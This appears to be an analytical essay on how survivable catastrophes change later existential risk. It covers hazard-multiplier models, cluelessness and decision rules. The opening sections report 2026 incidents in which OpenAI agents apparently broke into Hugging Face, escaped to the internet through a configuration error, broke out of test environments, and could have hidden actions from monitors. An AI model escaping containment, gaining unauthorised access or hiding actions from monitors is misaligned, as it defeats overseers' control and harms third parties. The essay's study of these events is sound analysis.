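The best polling comparison shows no rise in public concern about AI after the July incidents. Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By late September the figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 11-point rise came before the attack on Hugging Face, and the small fall afterwards could easily be chance.

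Polls on the speed of AI development look similar, although they are less comparable. In March, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to an Ipsos survey quoted in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In October, 64% told another pollster that AI was developing too fast. Support for regulation was also high before July. In May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent, according to Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

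The polls don't rule out a change in what people fear about AI, because a question about daily life could easily miss greater concern about losing control of AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but without results for the same question from before July, we can't tell whether the incidents raised that number.

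Even after the attack, more people feared human misuse (52%) than independent action by AI agents (33%). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. If people mainly learn to fear hacking, they may want better cyber defences, which would do less to prevent a loss of control.

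AI seems to have mattered in the congressional elections of November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined two issues. Many people oppose data centres because of their effects on electricity and water supplies, and voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. The poll therefore doesn't distinguish voters angry about their power bills from those frightened by what happened at Hugging Face.

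### What remained by December?

OpenAI's two pauses were short, totaling about 25 days, and neither covered all of the company's work. The first lasted two weeks in August. The company's fixes that month did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

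The second response was still better than the first. A similar sign in May had led to no pause, but in September OpenAI paused training and had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it repaired before it resumed training on 1 October.

Outside checks on those repairs are incomplete. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

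The White House accord has become more specific. On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are also due to announce controls by then to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", wording that closely describes the July incidents. They aim to have a committee of each board review compliance by the end of January 2027. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord's voluntary terms would not stop any of them from leaving.

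The Kill Switch bill was still in committee in Congress in late November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties in the House of Representatives formed an AI safety group that month, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. They also report that Democrats are rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents.

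The election made legislation more likely but didn't remove the main obstacle. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* notes that any AI law will have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so with the majorities Lau and colleagues give, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

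Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in November and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. The limit would be useful if both militaries observed it, but neither government has said how the other could check its compliance.

On this record, the incidents changed how at least one leading company supervises its own systems, and probably made politicians more interested in rules already under discussion. There is little sign that the incidents slowed AI development for more than a few weeks. But it is too early to call the warning a failure. The December meeting came only four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, and even the unusually fast agreements on reporting nuclear accidents took five months after Chernobyl.

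Waiting could be more dangerous with AI than it was with reactors. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That fear was too pessimistic in the short run, since the escape in September was a further warning. But in July, OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing only about a week after they had broken into Hugging Face, when a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials. The agents' written reasoning then helped the company work out what had happened. A system better at hiding its actions might set off no alert and leave nothing in its written reasoning for the new monitors to flag.

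## How can a model count an effect on later risk whose direction is uncertain?

Someone who can't tell whether a catastrophe would raise or lower later existential risk can still estimate how likely each outcome is, how large each effect would be and how long it would last. A simple model combines these guesses into a single estimate. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much any catastrophe changed existential risk.

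### The hazard multiplier

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is *r* in every year. The chance of getting through *T* years without one is then:

survival = (1 − *r*)^*T*

At a yearly hazard of 0.2%, the chance of getting through 50 years is 90.5%. This hazard is slightly above the 0.18% that follows from Ord's one in six.

Now suppose a catastrophe multiplies the hazard by *m* for *k* years, after which it returns to normal. This hazard multiplier is above 1 if the catastrophe is harmful and below 1 if it is protective. Survival over the whole period becomes:

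survival = (1 − *m* × *r*)^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(*T* − *k*)

If the change lasts 50 years and *m* is 1.5, the chance of surviving those years falls by 4.9%, to 86.1%. If *m* is 0.8, it rises by 2.0%, to 92.3%. The chance of surviving any longer period changes by the same proportions, because the risk in later years is unchanged.

The catastrophe is harmful on balance if the bad case has more than about a 29% chance, since 29% of 4.9 equals 71% of 2.0. Someone who thought protection twice as likely as harm should still expect net harm, because the harm in this example is more than twice as large as the benefit.

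When the total risk is small, a shortcut gives nearly the same answers:

proportional loss of survival ≈ (*m* − 1) × *r* × *k*

An effect's size and duration count equally. The two effects of the hypothetical pandemic in the first section cancelled out because a 30% increase for 20 years and a 10% decrease for 60 years both come to six years' worth of the normal hazard. If the damage in the present example lasted only 20 years but the protection still lasted 50, the catastrophe would be harmful on balance only if the bad case had a chance of at least about 50%.

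The shortcut also works when the same catastrophe both raises and lowers the hazard. Suppose it raises the hazard by 50% for ten years while governments recover, and new safeguards then lower it by 10% for 40 years. The increase adds about five years' worth of normal hazard and the decrease removes about four, so the catastrophe raises later risk slightly overall. If the safeguards lasted ten years longer, the two effects would cancel out.

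A catastrophe that humanity might survive could itself turn out to be existential. If there is a 1% chance of that, the chance of survival falls by a further 1% whatever happens afterwards. A 15% chance of the bad case is then enough to make the catastrophe harmful on balance. If the direct chance is 2%, the catastrophe is harmful even if every surviving society becomes safer. In Clare's model of great-power war, the direct danger was far larger than the later effects.

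The direct danger matters to someone deciding whether to prevent a catastrophe, but survivors only need to know how the catastrophe has changed their future risk.

### Why uncertainty doesn't simply cancel

A catastrophe that is equally likely to raise or lower the hazard by the same amount still changes the average chance of survival over a long enough period. Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over a period, and the chance of surviving that period is *e* to the power of minus that total, where *e* is about 2.718. With a cumulative hazard of 1, the chance is 37%.

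Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely to eliminate this hazard or to double it, so that *m* is 0 or 2. The chance of survival is 100% if the hazard is eliminated and 14% if it doubles, an average of 57%, compared with 37% at the normal hazard. Out of 100 worlds at the normal hazard, 63 suffer an existential catastrophe. Eliminating the hazard saves all 63, but doubling it adds only 23 more catastrophes, because most worlds would have suffered one anyway.

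This hardly matters over short periods. A hazard of 0.2% a year adds up to only 0.1 over 50 years, and the same gamble then raises survival from 90.5% to just 90.9%. The gain is small because few worlds would have perished anyway, so little of the extra hazard is wasted on them. A slightly worse gamble, with an equal chance of multiplying the hazard by 0 or 2.2, would be harmful overall, lowering survival from 90.5% to 90.1%.

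The table returns to the earlier multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8 and shows what happens if the change lasts longer.

| Duration of the change | Survival if *m* = 1.5 | Survival if *m* = 0.8 | Chance of the bad case at which the effects balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% lower | 0.4% higher | 29% |
| 50 years | 4.9% lower | 2.0% higher | 29% |
| 100 years | 9.5% lower | 4.1% higher | 30% |
| 500 years | 39% lower | 22% higher | 36% |

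For changes that last a century or less, we therefore only need to know whether the average multiplier is above or below 1. All of this assumes that we can assign rough probabilities to the two cases. Someone with no basis for doing so faces a harder problem, which philosophers call cluelessness.

### Does a disaster cause danger or reveal it?

The multiplier compares a world after a catastrophe with the same world without it. A catastrophe can also reveal that the world was already more dangerous than people thought, but the multiplier does not include that change in belief.

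Suppose the yearly chance of some kind of disaster is either 1% or 5%, and the two are equally likely. A disaster then happens. It was five times as likely at the higher rate, so the odds of the higher rate are now 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

Suppose the existential hazard is 0.1% a year in the safer world and 0.3% in the more dangerous one. The best estimate was 0.2% before the disaster and is 0.27% afterwards, even if the disaster did not change the hazard in either world. If people respond with safeguards that cut the hazard by a fifth in either world, the estimate falls only to 0.21%, which is still slightly higher than before the disaster, although the true multiplier is 0.8.

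A year without a disaster lowers the estimate slightly, to 0.198%. These changes in belief cancel exactly when averaged over years with and without disasters, so nobody should expect what they learn to raise or lower their estimate. The safeguards' effect doesn't cancel. Someone deciding whether to prevent a disaster should therefore count only what it would cause, plus the value of anything people would learn from it and use. Someone forecasting risk after a disaster should count both what it caused and the change in belief.

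The conditional forecasts about AI may have combined the effects of a disaster with what it would reveal about how dangerous the world already was. Researchers could separate the two by asking forecasters to compare two worlds with the same hidden fault. In one, the fault causes a disaster, and in the other, an operator happens to prevent it. The worlds start out equally dangerous, so any difference in later risk comes from the disaster itself.

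What people learn can also change their behaviour, for better or worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by the economists Growiec and Prettner, who found that recognising a larger existential threat can make a person do less about it. People who doubt they have a future become more impatient, and so less willing to give up anything now to protect it.

### Counting the same risk twice

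Suppose the risk from engineered pandemics this century is 3% if the great powers stay at peace and 5% if they fight, and the chance of war is one in three. The overall pandemic risk is then about 3.7%, which already includes 0.7 points from the possibility of war. Adding those 0.7 points to the total as the risk from war would count them twice. Ord's measure of a risk factor avoids this mistake by starting with the total risk and subtracting the risk that would remain without the factor.

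Risks from direct causes can be added up more safely. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) splits the risk per century into biological and non-biological catastrophes, assuming that the two won't both happen in the same century. War should add a third term only for the chance that the fighting itself would be existential, because its other effects work by increasing one of the first two terms.

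Two risk factors can also overlap. If the hazard would be 0.1% a year without either of them, and each multiplies it by 1.5, the hazard with both is 0.225%. Removing either one lowers the hazard by 0.075 percentage points. Removing both lowers it by 0.125 points, which is less than the 0.15 points from adding the two separate reductions.

Applying the hazard multiplier to an estimate such as Ord's also involves some double counting, because such estimates already allow for the possibility that civilisation will suffer a terrible war or pandemic. Suppose the average annual hazard is 0.2%, and forecasters expect a third of the coming years to fall in the aftermath of a catastrophe that raises the hazard by half. The hazard in ordinary years must then be about 0.17%, and the hazard in the aftermath 0.26%, rather than the 0.3% found by applying the multiplier to the average. Over 50 years, the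 catastrophe lowers survival by 4.2%, not 4.9%.

### Damage to the layers of defence

A single multiplier doesn't explain how a catastrophe changes later risk. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops catastrophes from starting, response stops them from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover. The chance that a given danger causes extinction is then:

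*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. Halving any one of them halves the total.

Because the terms multiply, moderate damage to every layer raises the total risk a lot. If a world war made each layer 20% more likely to fail, the risk would rise by 73%. To offset this by improving the response alone, people would have to cut the response's chance of failure by 42% for every danger.

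For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe global catastrophes as an important type of risk factor. They worry particularly about two catastrophes in quick succession, which could cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. Their small-scale example is the 1977 runway collision of two airliners in Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion forced them to taxi on the runway, which removed the usual separation between planes taxiing and planes taking off.

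The formula covers a fixed period, such as the years to 2100, and does not include recovery time. But the danger from a second catastrophe depends heavily on how long the damage from the first lasts. If another global catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within five years of the first is 10%, and the chance within 50 years is 64%.

The model also leaves out interactions between layers and between dangers, some of which may raise risk while others lower it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment but also make it harder for terrorists to organise.

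### Effects that fade

The hazard multiplier lasts *k* years, but real effects rarely end on a particular date. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines the objection that our influence on the future gradually fades. People today might make it much more likely that good institutions exist in 100 years without making it noticeably more likely that they exist in a million. Tarsney built two models, one in which humanity spreads through space and one in which it stays on Earth. In both, an action's effect on the probability of a good state of the world shrinks over time.

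When a disaster leads governments to build a safeguard, the disaster's effect on whether the safeguard exists can shrink over time, because governments may abandon it or might have built it later anyway. Suppose that each year governments have a 2% chance of abandoning the safeguard if they have it, and a 1% chance of adopting it if they don't. The disaster's effect then shrinks by 3% a year. After a century, the safeguard is only about 5 percentage points more likely to exist than if there had been no disaster.

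Over all future years, this adds up to about 33 extra years of protection, so *k* should be roughly 33. That is less than the 50 years that the average safeguard lasts before governments abandon it. The same reasoning applies to damage. If a society would have lost trust anyway, or regains it quickly, the disaster's effect is shorter than the drop in trust afterward suggests.

### Does the dangerous period end?

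David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* compares what a reduction in risk is worth under different assumptions about later centuries. In the simplest version, which comes from Ord, each century has the same value *v* and the same existential risk *r*, so the expected value of the future is:

value = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. Humanity probably won't last long at that level of risk, so changing the risk for a single century can't matter very much. Changing it for every century matters more, but Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will still reduce risk in the distant future.

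The alternative is the "time of perils" hypothesis, under which risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives a few dangerous centuries. Thorstad's formulas don't include survivable catastrophes, but applying the earlier multipliers to the formulas is easy. The table gives gains and losses as multiples of the value of a century like this one.

| Assumption | If *m* = 1.5 | If *m* = 0.8 | Chance of the bad case at which the effects balance |
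|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is always 20%, and the catastrophe changes it for one century | −0.5 | +0.2 | 29% |
| Risk is always 20%, and the catastrophe changes it for ever | −1.7 | +1.3 | 43% |
| Risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in later ones, and the catastrophe changes only this century's risk | −100 | +40 | 29% |

If we are in a time of perils, the same temporary change in risk is 200 times as important, because surviving this century would open up a very long future. This assumption doesn't affect whether the catastrophe is harmful on balance.

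A catastrophe could also do harm by delaying the safe period. If it delayed that period by a century but left this century's risk unchanged, humanity would have to survive a second century of 20% risk. This would shorten humanity's expected future by about 159 centuries, more than raising this century's risk by half would.

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. Without it, he argues, high existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable, because something else will probably destroy humanity later. In *Three mistakes*, he applies this to an earlier estimate that preventing biological catastrophes would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. With a 20% total risk per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. That risk would also raise the cost per year of life saved by a pandemic safeguard that a disaster had prompted.

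### Setbacks and safety spending

A catastrophe that slowed technology could delay the end of the dangerous period. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a reason to think that the period will end. In its model, more advanced technology is more dangerous, but governments can give up some consumption to make it safer. Poor societies give up little. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls.

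The hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In this illustration, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

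In that illustration, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten dangerous years. On the same numbers, a catastrophe that set technology back ten years would lower that chance by about 0.6 points, and a 50-year setback would lower it by about 2 points.

The 50-year setback would at first reduce the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 0.04%, but humanity would then have to repeat those 50 years of technological development before reaching the safer period, like the survivors in the earlier model of rebuilding after a collapse. Someone who looked only at the next few decades would miss this delay and conclude that the catastrophe had made humanity safer. The fixed hazard multiplier can give the wrong sign for a disaster like this because it assumes that the hazard returns to normal.

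Two of the model's assumptions matter particularly for survivable catastrophes. The first is that governments respond ideally to the technology they have and expect to have, whatever happened in the past. They therefore learn nothing from a frightening disaster, and lasting distrust doesn't make them less effective. In the model, all the harm comes from lost technology, and inoculation can't occur.

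The other assumption is that technology and safety advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which safety improves with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. In that case, faster technological progress raises the total risk, and in their example it makes an eventual catastrophe certain. By the same logic, a disaster that slowed dangerous technology more than safety could help humanity survive. Beckstead and Mindermann disagreed about this.

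The harm from a setback also depends on whether the danger comes from inventing new technologies or from living with existing ones. If each invention carries a fixed risk whenever it happens, a disaster that only postpones inventions leaves the total risk unchanged. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that some technological growth usually minimises risk, because dangerous technology already exists.

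*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a more pessimistic case in which the hazard keeps rising as consumption grows. In one version, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the yearly hazard. A catastrophe that halved consumption would lower the hazard for as long as people stayed poorer than they would otherwise have been, possibly permanently. Because this case has no later safe period, the setback would postpone the higher risks without delaying safety. So whether a setback helps depends largely on whether greater wealth eventually makes humanity safer.

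### Lasting knowledge in models of AI

Several models from 2026 apply these ideas to the period when AI advances rapidly to very high capability. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), half of the hazard comes from having AI at a given level of capability, and half from moving to a higher level. The baseline chance of catastrophe is 75%, which matches a forecast by the AI Futures Project.

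In this model, a year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. If a disaster led developers to pause at the start and spend a year on safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 39%, ignoring any hazard during the pause. But if the disaster stopped safety research too, for example by closing laboratories, later hazards would stay the same, and humanity would have spent an extra year exposed to the existing systems.

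The effect also depends on when the disaster happens. In the baseline of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of AI's development. Suppose a disaster at the halfway point leads to safety research that halves all later hazard. If the total hazard is the same as in *Prizes*, the chance of surviving the second half rises from 35% to 59%. The same research near the end would help much less.

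A disaster might also slow AI without any formal pause, by reducing investment, but the delay could be short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how long AI takes to reach a milestone when the resources behind it are growing. Suppose those resources double every year, progress is proportional to the resources that developers spend on research, and a milestone is five years away. If developers permanently halved the share they spend on research, the milestone would arrive only about one year later, because growth would soon make up for the smaller share. A disaster might therefore need to change much more than funding to give people substantial extra time.

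With hazards this large, uncertainty about the multiplier matters even over a few years. If an AI disaster at the start were equally likely to halve the hazard or to raise it by half, the average chance of survival would rise from 25% to 31%. But whether the disaster raised or lowered the hazard, and by how much, would depend on what companies and governments did next. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk depends on market structure, scarce resources and institutions as well as technical problems.

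## How should one decide when the direction of the effect is unknown?

The break-even calculation requires a probability that the catastrophe will do long-run harm, and many philosophers doubt that the evidence supports any particular number. Suppose a government can fund a programme to prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill 100 million people but might leave the survivors better prepared for a worse catastrophe. If effects on the distant future count, funding the programme is surprisingly hard to justify, even though almost everyone would say that the government should do it.

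### Simple and complex cluelessness

Nobody can foresee most of the consequences of any act. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay changes when other people get home, and therefore which children they conceive, which might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But refusing to help could lead to the dictator just as easily. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. For each story in which helping causes harm, there is an equally plausible one in which refusing does, so the two get equal probability and make no difference to which act has the higher expected value.

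An act's unforeseen effects rarely cancel out. If an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the numbers of good and bad effects will typically differ by about 80. The effects cancel only in expectation, because nobody can predict whether there will be more good ones or more bad ones.

The philosopher James Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If you know nothing about a book's colour, it seems to give a probability of one half that the book is red, since the book is either red or not. But if you list ten possible colours, the probability becomes one tenth. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle fails, and that everyone accepts some version of it for a coin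 toss. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases does not hold and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect one option to have much better long-run effects, specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. A pandemic's effects on trust and preparedness create this problem. The 1918 influenza seems to have reduced social trust, while fear of biological attack after 2001 led to a vaccine that later helped against mpox. These effects aren't symmetrical, so we have no reason to treat them as equally strong. A pandemic would also change who is born for centuries, but we can ignore those effects because we have no specific reason to expect them to make the future better or worse overall.

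The same is true of most catastrophes short of extinction, but some are less uncertain than others. In a great-power war, the direct danger to humanity could easily outweigh any later benefit. A pandemic that killed just over 1% of the world's people would pose little direct danger to humanity, so its net effect on existential risk depends almost entirely on how the survivors respond.

Greaves points out that decisions about going to war, raising taxes or having children have the same structure, and that few people find them paralysing. She concludes that either the worry about cluelessness is excessive or she hasn't found its real source.

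### Three rules applied to the pandemic

As an invented example, suppose the pandemic would raise existential risk by 0.3 percentage points in the bad case and lower it by 0.2 points in the good case. It would then raise risk on average if the bad case is more than 40% likely.

How much such changes in risk matter depends on whether future people count. An existential catastrophe could kill all eight billion people alive today, so if only they count, 100 million deaths are equivalent to a 1.25-percentage-point rise in risk. If future people count too, changes in risk matter far more. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, quotes an estimate by Bostrom that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, the good case would be worth 200,000 times the pandemic's death toll.

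**Use a best guess.** The first rule is to "run the numbers" and pick the option with the highest expected value (Lewis 2023, *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*). Under this rule, someone who gives the bad case a 60% chance should fund the programme. The rule always gives an answer, and Greaves accepts that it may turn out to be correct.

This rule can make the answer depend on a difference in probability that nobody can defend. If future generations are given the weight Bostrom gives them, a government should prevent the pandemic if it puts the chance of the bad case at 41%, but let it happen if it puts the chance at 39%. Mogensen calls the rule naive because the evidence doesn't justify such precision. *Should you go with your best guess?* similarly disputes that rationality requires a determinate belief about every question.

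The evidence may support only a range of probabilities for the bad case, say from 30% to 70%. The pandemic's average effect would then run from a 0.05-point fall in risk to a 0.15-point rise. Mogensen discusses the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. If future generations count, neither funding the programme nor refusing is better on every probability, so the government may do either.

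This reflects the evidence more accurately but gives no guidance where people most want it. Greaves objects that such a permissive rule makes the choice look like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good piles of hay, when the options may be very unequal. A stricter rule permits an option only if it is best on every probability, which makes both funding and refusing wrong. She finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible, which at least explains why the decision feels so uncomfortable.

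The maximality rule also permits people to turn down a guaranteed gain. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet pays $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5, but the rule allows someone with a wide enough range of probabilities for the event to refuse each bet in turn.

A more cautious rule chooses the option with the best worst case. Here it favours funding, since refusing could raise risk by 0.15 points and funding leaves it unchanged. Mogensen objects that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He considers no rule better than maximality overall. He is still inclined to believe the more conventional conclusions about which causes do the most good, but he doesn't know how to defend them.

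*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting aside the people for whom we can't tell which option is better and deciding on behalf of the rest. Each person alive today has on average a 1.25% chance of dying in the pandemic, and its later effect on their survival is much smaller, so prevention is better for them on every probability in the range. We can't tell whether prevention is better for future generations, so bracketing sets them aside, and on this approach the government should fund the programme.

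A simple version of bracketing can recommend an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose a disease will break out in either the north or the south, and nobody can say how likely each is. Plan A saves one person in the capital and ten in the region with the outbreak. Plan B saves 20 people in the other region. Wherever the disease appears, B saves 20 lives and A saves 11. But nobody can tell which plan is better for the north, or which is better for the south, so the simple version sets both regions aside and recommends A because it saves the person in the capital.

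Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. This version considers the whole country together and chooses B. Both versions can still rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues propose a way of planning ahead that avoids losing value through such circles, but they accept that it may not recommend gathering information when that seems required.

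The table shows what each rule recommends for the pandemic.

| Rule | If only living people count | If future generations count at Bostrom's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, 60% chance of the bad case | Fund | Fund |
| Best guess, 35% chance of the bad case | Fund | Refuse |
| Maximality, range of 30% to 70% | Fund | Either is permissible |
| Bracketing | Fund | Fund |

### The case from lives at stake now

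If only living people count, all the rules give the same answer, even under much more optimistic assumptions about warnings. To make up for 100 million deaths, the pandemic would have to cut existential risk by 1.25 percentage points, more than a third of Ord's entire estimate for engineered pandemics. COVID-19 did not cut it by nearly that much.

Standard cost-benefit analysis can justify more government spending to prevent nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people, even without counting future generations. If a set of measures cost the United States $400 billion over a decade and lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life saved, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit would be $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion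 after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About $510 billion of this would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone would exceed the cost.

Our pandemic would kill one-fiftieth as many people, so by the same method, lowering its chance by 0.1 percentage points would be worth only about $13 billion to the United States. To justify the $400 billion cost, the measures would have to lower its chance by about three points, which is possible only if such a pandemic is fairly likely to begin with. A cheaper programme, or one whose cost several countries shared, could be much easier to justify. In both cases, the main uncertainty is how much the measures would reduce the risk, since the 0.1-point figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

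Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in deciding what to do. Its proponents can object that the cost-benefit case leaves out the long-run effect, which could be very large. For someone who gives the bad case a 35% chance, the pandemic's expected long-run benefit is worth 25,000 times its death toll.

The objection holds if one accepts its premises, but it makes 100 million deaths depend on whether a guess is 35% or 45%, which is a good reason to doubt that such a guess should decide the matter. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend strong longtermism, think that no plausible degree of imprecision undermines their argument for work such as reducing the risk from AI. Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident because attempts to protect the future can backfire. For example, research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone make a biological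 weapon. Our programme could backfire in this way too, so its designers would need to avoid the most dangerous kinds of research.

Democratic governments have another reason to rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Voters would soon reject a policy that imposed extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. A policy based on voters' own safety could last, and it would pay for many of the same measures, such as early detection of new pathogens. It would give less support to refuges that help a few survivors rebuild, because these protect hardly anyone alive today.

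### Is it wrong to hope for a disaster, or to allow one?

One can reasonably hope that people will learn from a pandemic if it comes. Hoping for a pandemic is different, because it means welcoming the deaths, or at least accepting them, for a lesson people may never learn. A private hope doesn't kill anyone, but an official who half wants a crisis may work less hard to prevent it.

Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. On this view, releasing a virus to teach the world a lesson would be worse than declining to fund the programme. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that the distinction matters in itself. Even those who accept it usually think it doesn't excuse people who allow harm to those they have a duty to protect, and protecting citizens is one of a government's main duties.

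The reason for not preventing a catastrophe also matters. A health minister who allows a pandemic because she spent the money on malaria instead would be glad if nobody caught the disease. A minister who lets it spread so that the public will take biosecurity seriously needs people to die for the plan to work. The second minister uses the victims as a means, which many moral theories forbid even when the total benefit is greater. The victims haven't agreed to die so that others will learn from it, and most would refuse.

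In the Tuskegee study, officials allowed harm for the sake of knowledge. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed several hundred black men with syphilis without treating them, and it continued to withhold treatment after penicillin became the standard cure. After the press exposed the study in 1972, it also harmed people who had not taken part. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated that the disclosure shortened the life expectancy of black men at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, because distrust kept many of them away from doctors.

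A government that secretly allowed a pandemic would risk a similar but much larger loss of trust. In the example, someone who gives the bad case a 35% chance expects the pandemic to lower existential risk by 0.025 points. If there were a 10% chance that the secret came out, and the resulting distrust added 0.3 points, they would instead expect the pandemic to raise existential risk. Many people would have to keep the secret, so 10% is probably too low. The argument for allowing a disaster is therefore weak even for a consequentialist who ignores the victims' rights.

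### Getting the warning without the harm

Drills are the most direct substitute for a pandemic. In June 2001, former American officials took part in Dark Winter, a simulated smallpox attack, and quickly ran out of vaccine. The American government later bought enough for the whole population, but the anthrax letters came only a few months after the exercise, so it is hard to say how much the drill contributed. A 2016 British exercise, Cygnus, found that the country wasn't ready for a severe influenza pandemic. The British government had carried out only some of the report's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived, and didn't publish the report until October 2020. A drill can find weaknesses, but it puts little pressure on anyone to fix them if the results stay secret.

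Demonstrations can reach more people. In 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a missile treaty with Gorbachev, though the film was at most one of many influences on that decision.

Some demonstrations are dangerous in themselves. In 2018 Canadian scientists described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. This was a clear warning that someone could do the same with smallpox, but it also gave useful information to anyone who wanted to try. Showing officials such evidence in private is safer, although it loses most of the public pressure.

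Near misses are more convincing than drills because they really happened, as long as investigators explain how close each one came to disaster. Confidential reporting like that used in aviation can reveal many of them.

Finally, officials can draft laws and budgets in advance, so that alarm over even a small outbreak is enough to get them adopted. They should choose the conditions that trigger action as carefully as the policy itself. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Bank sold bonds that would release money in a future pandemic. The conditions were so strict that the bonds didn't pay out, at about $196 million, until April 2020, after COVID-19 had spread around the world.

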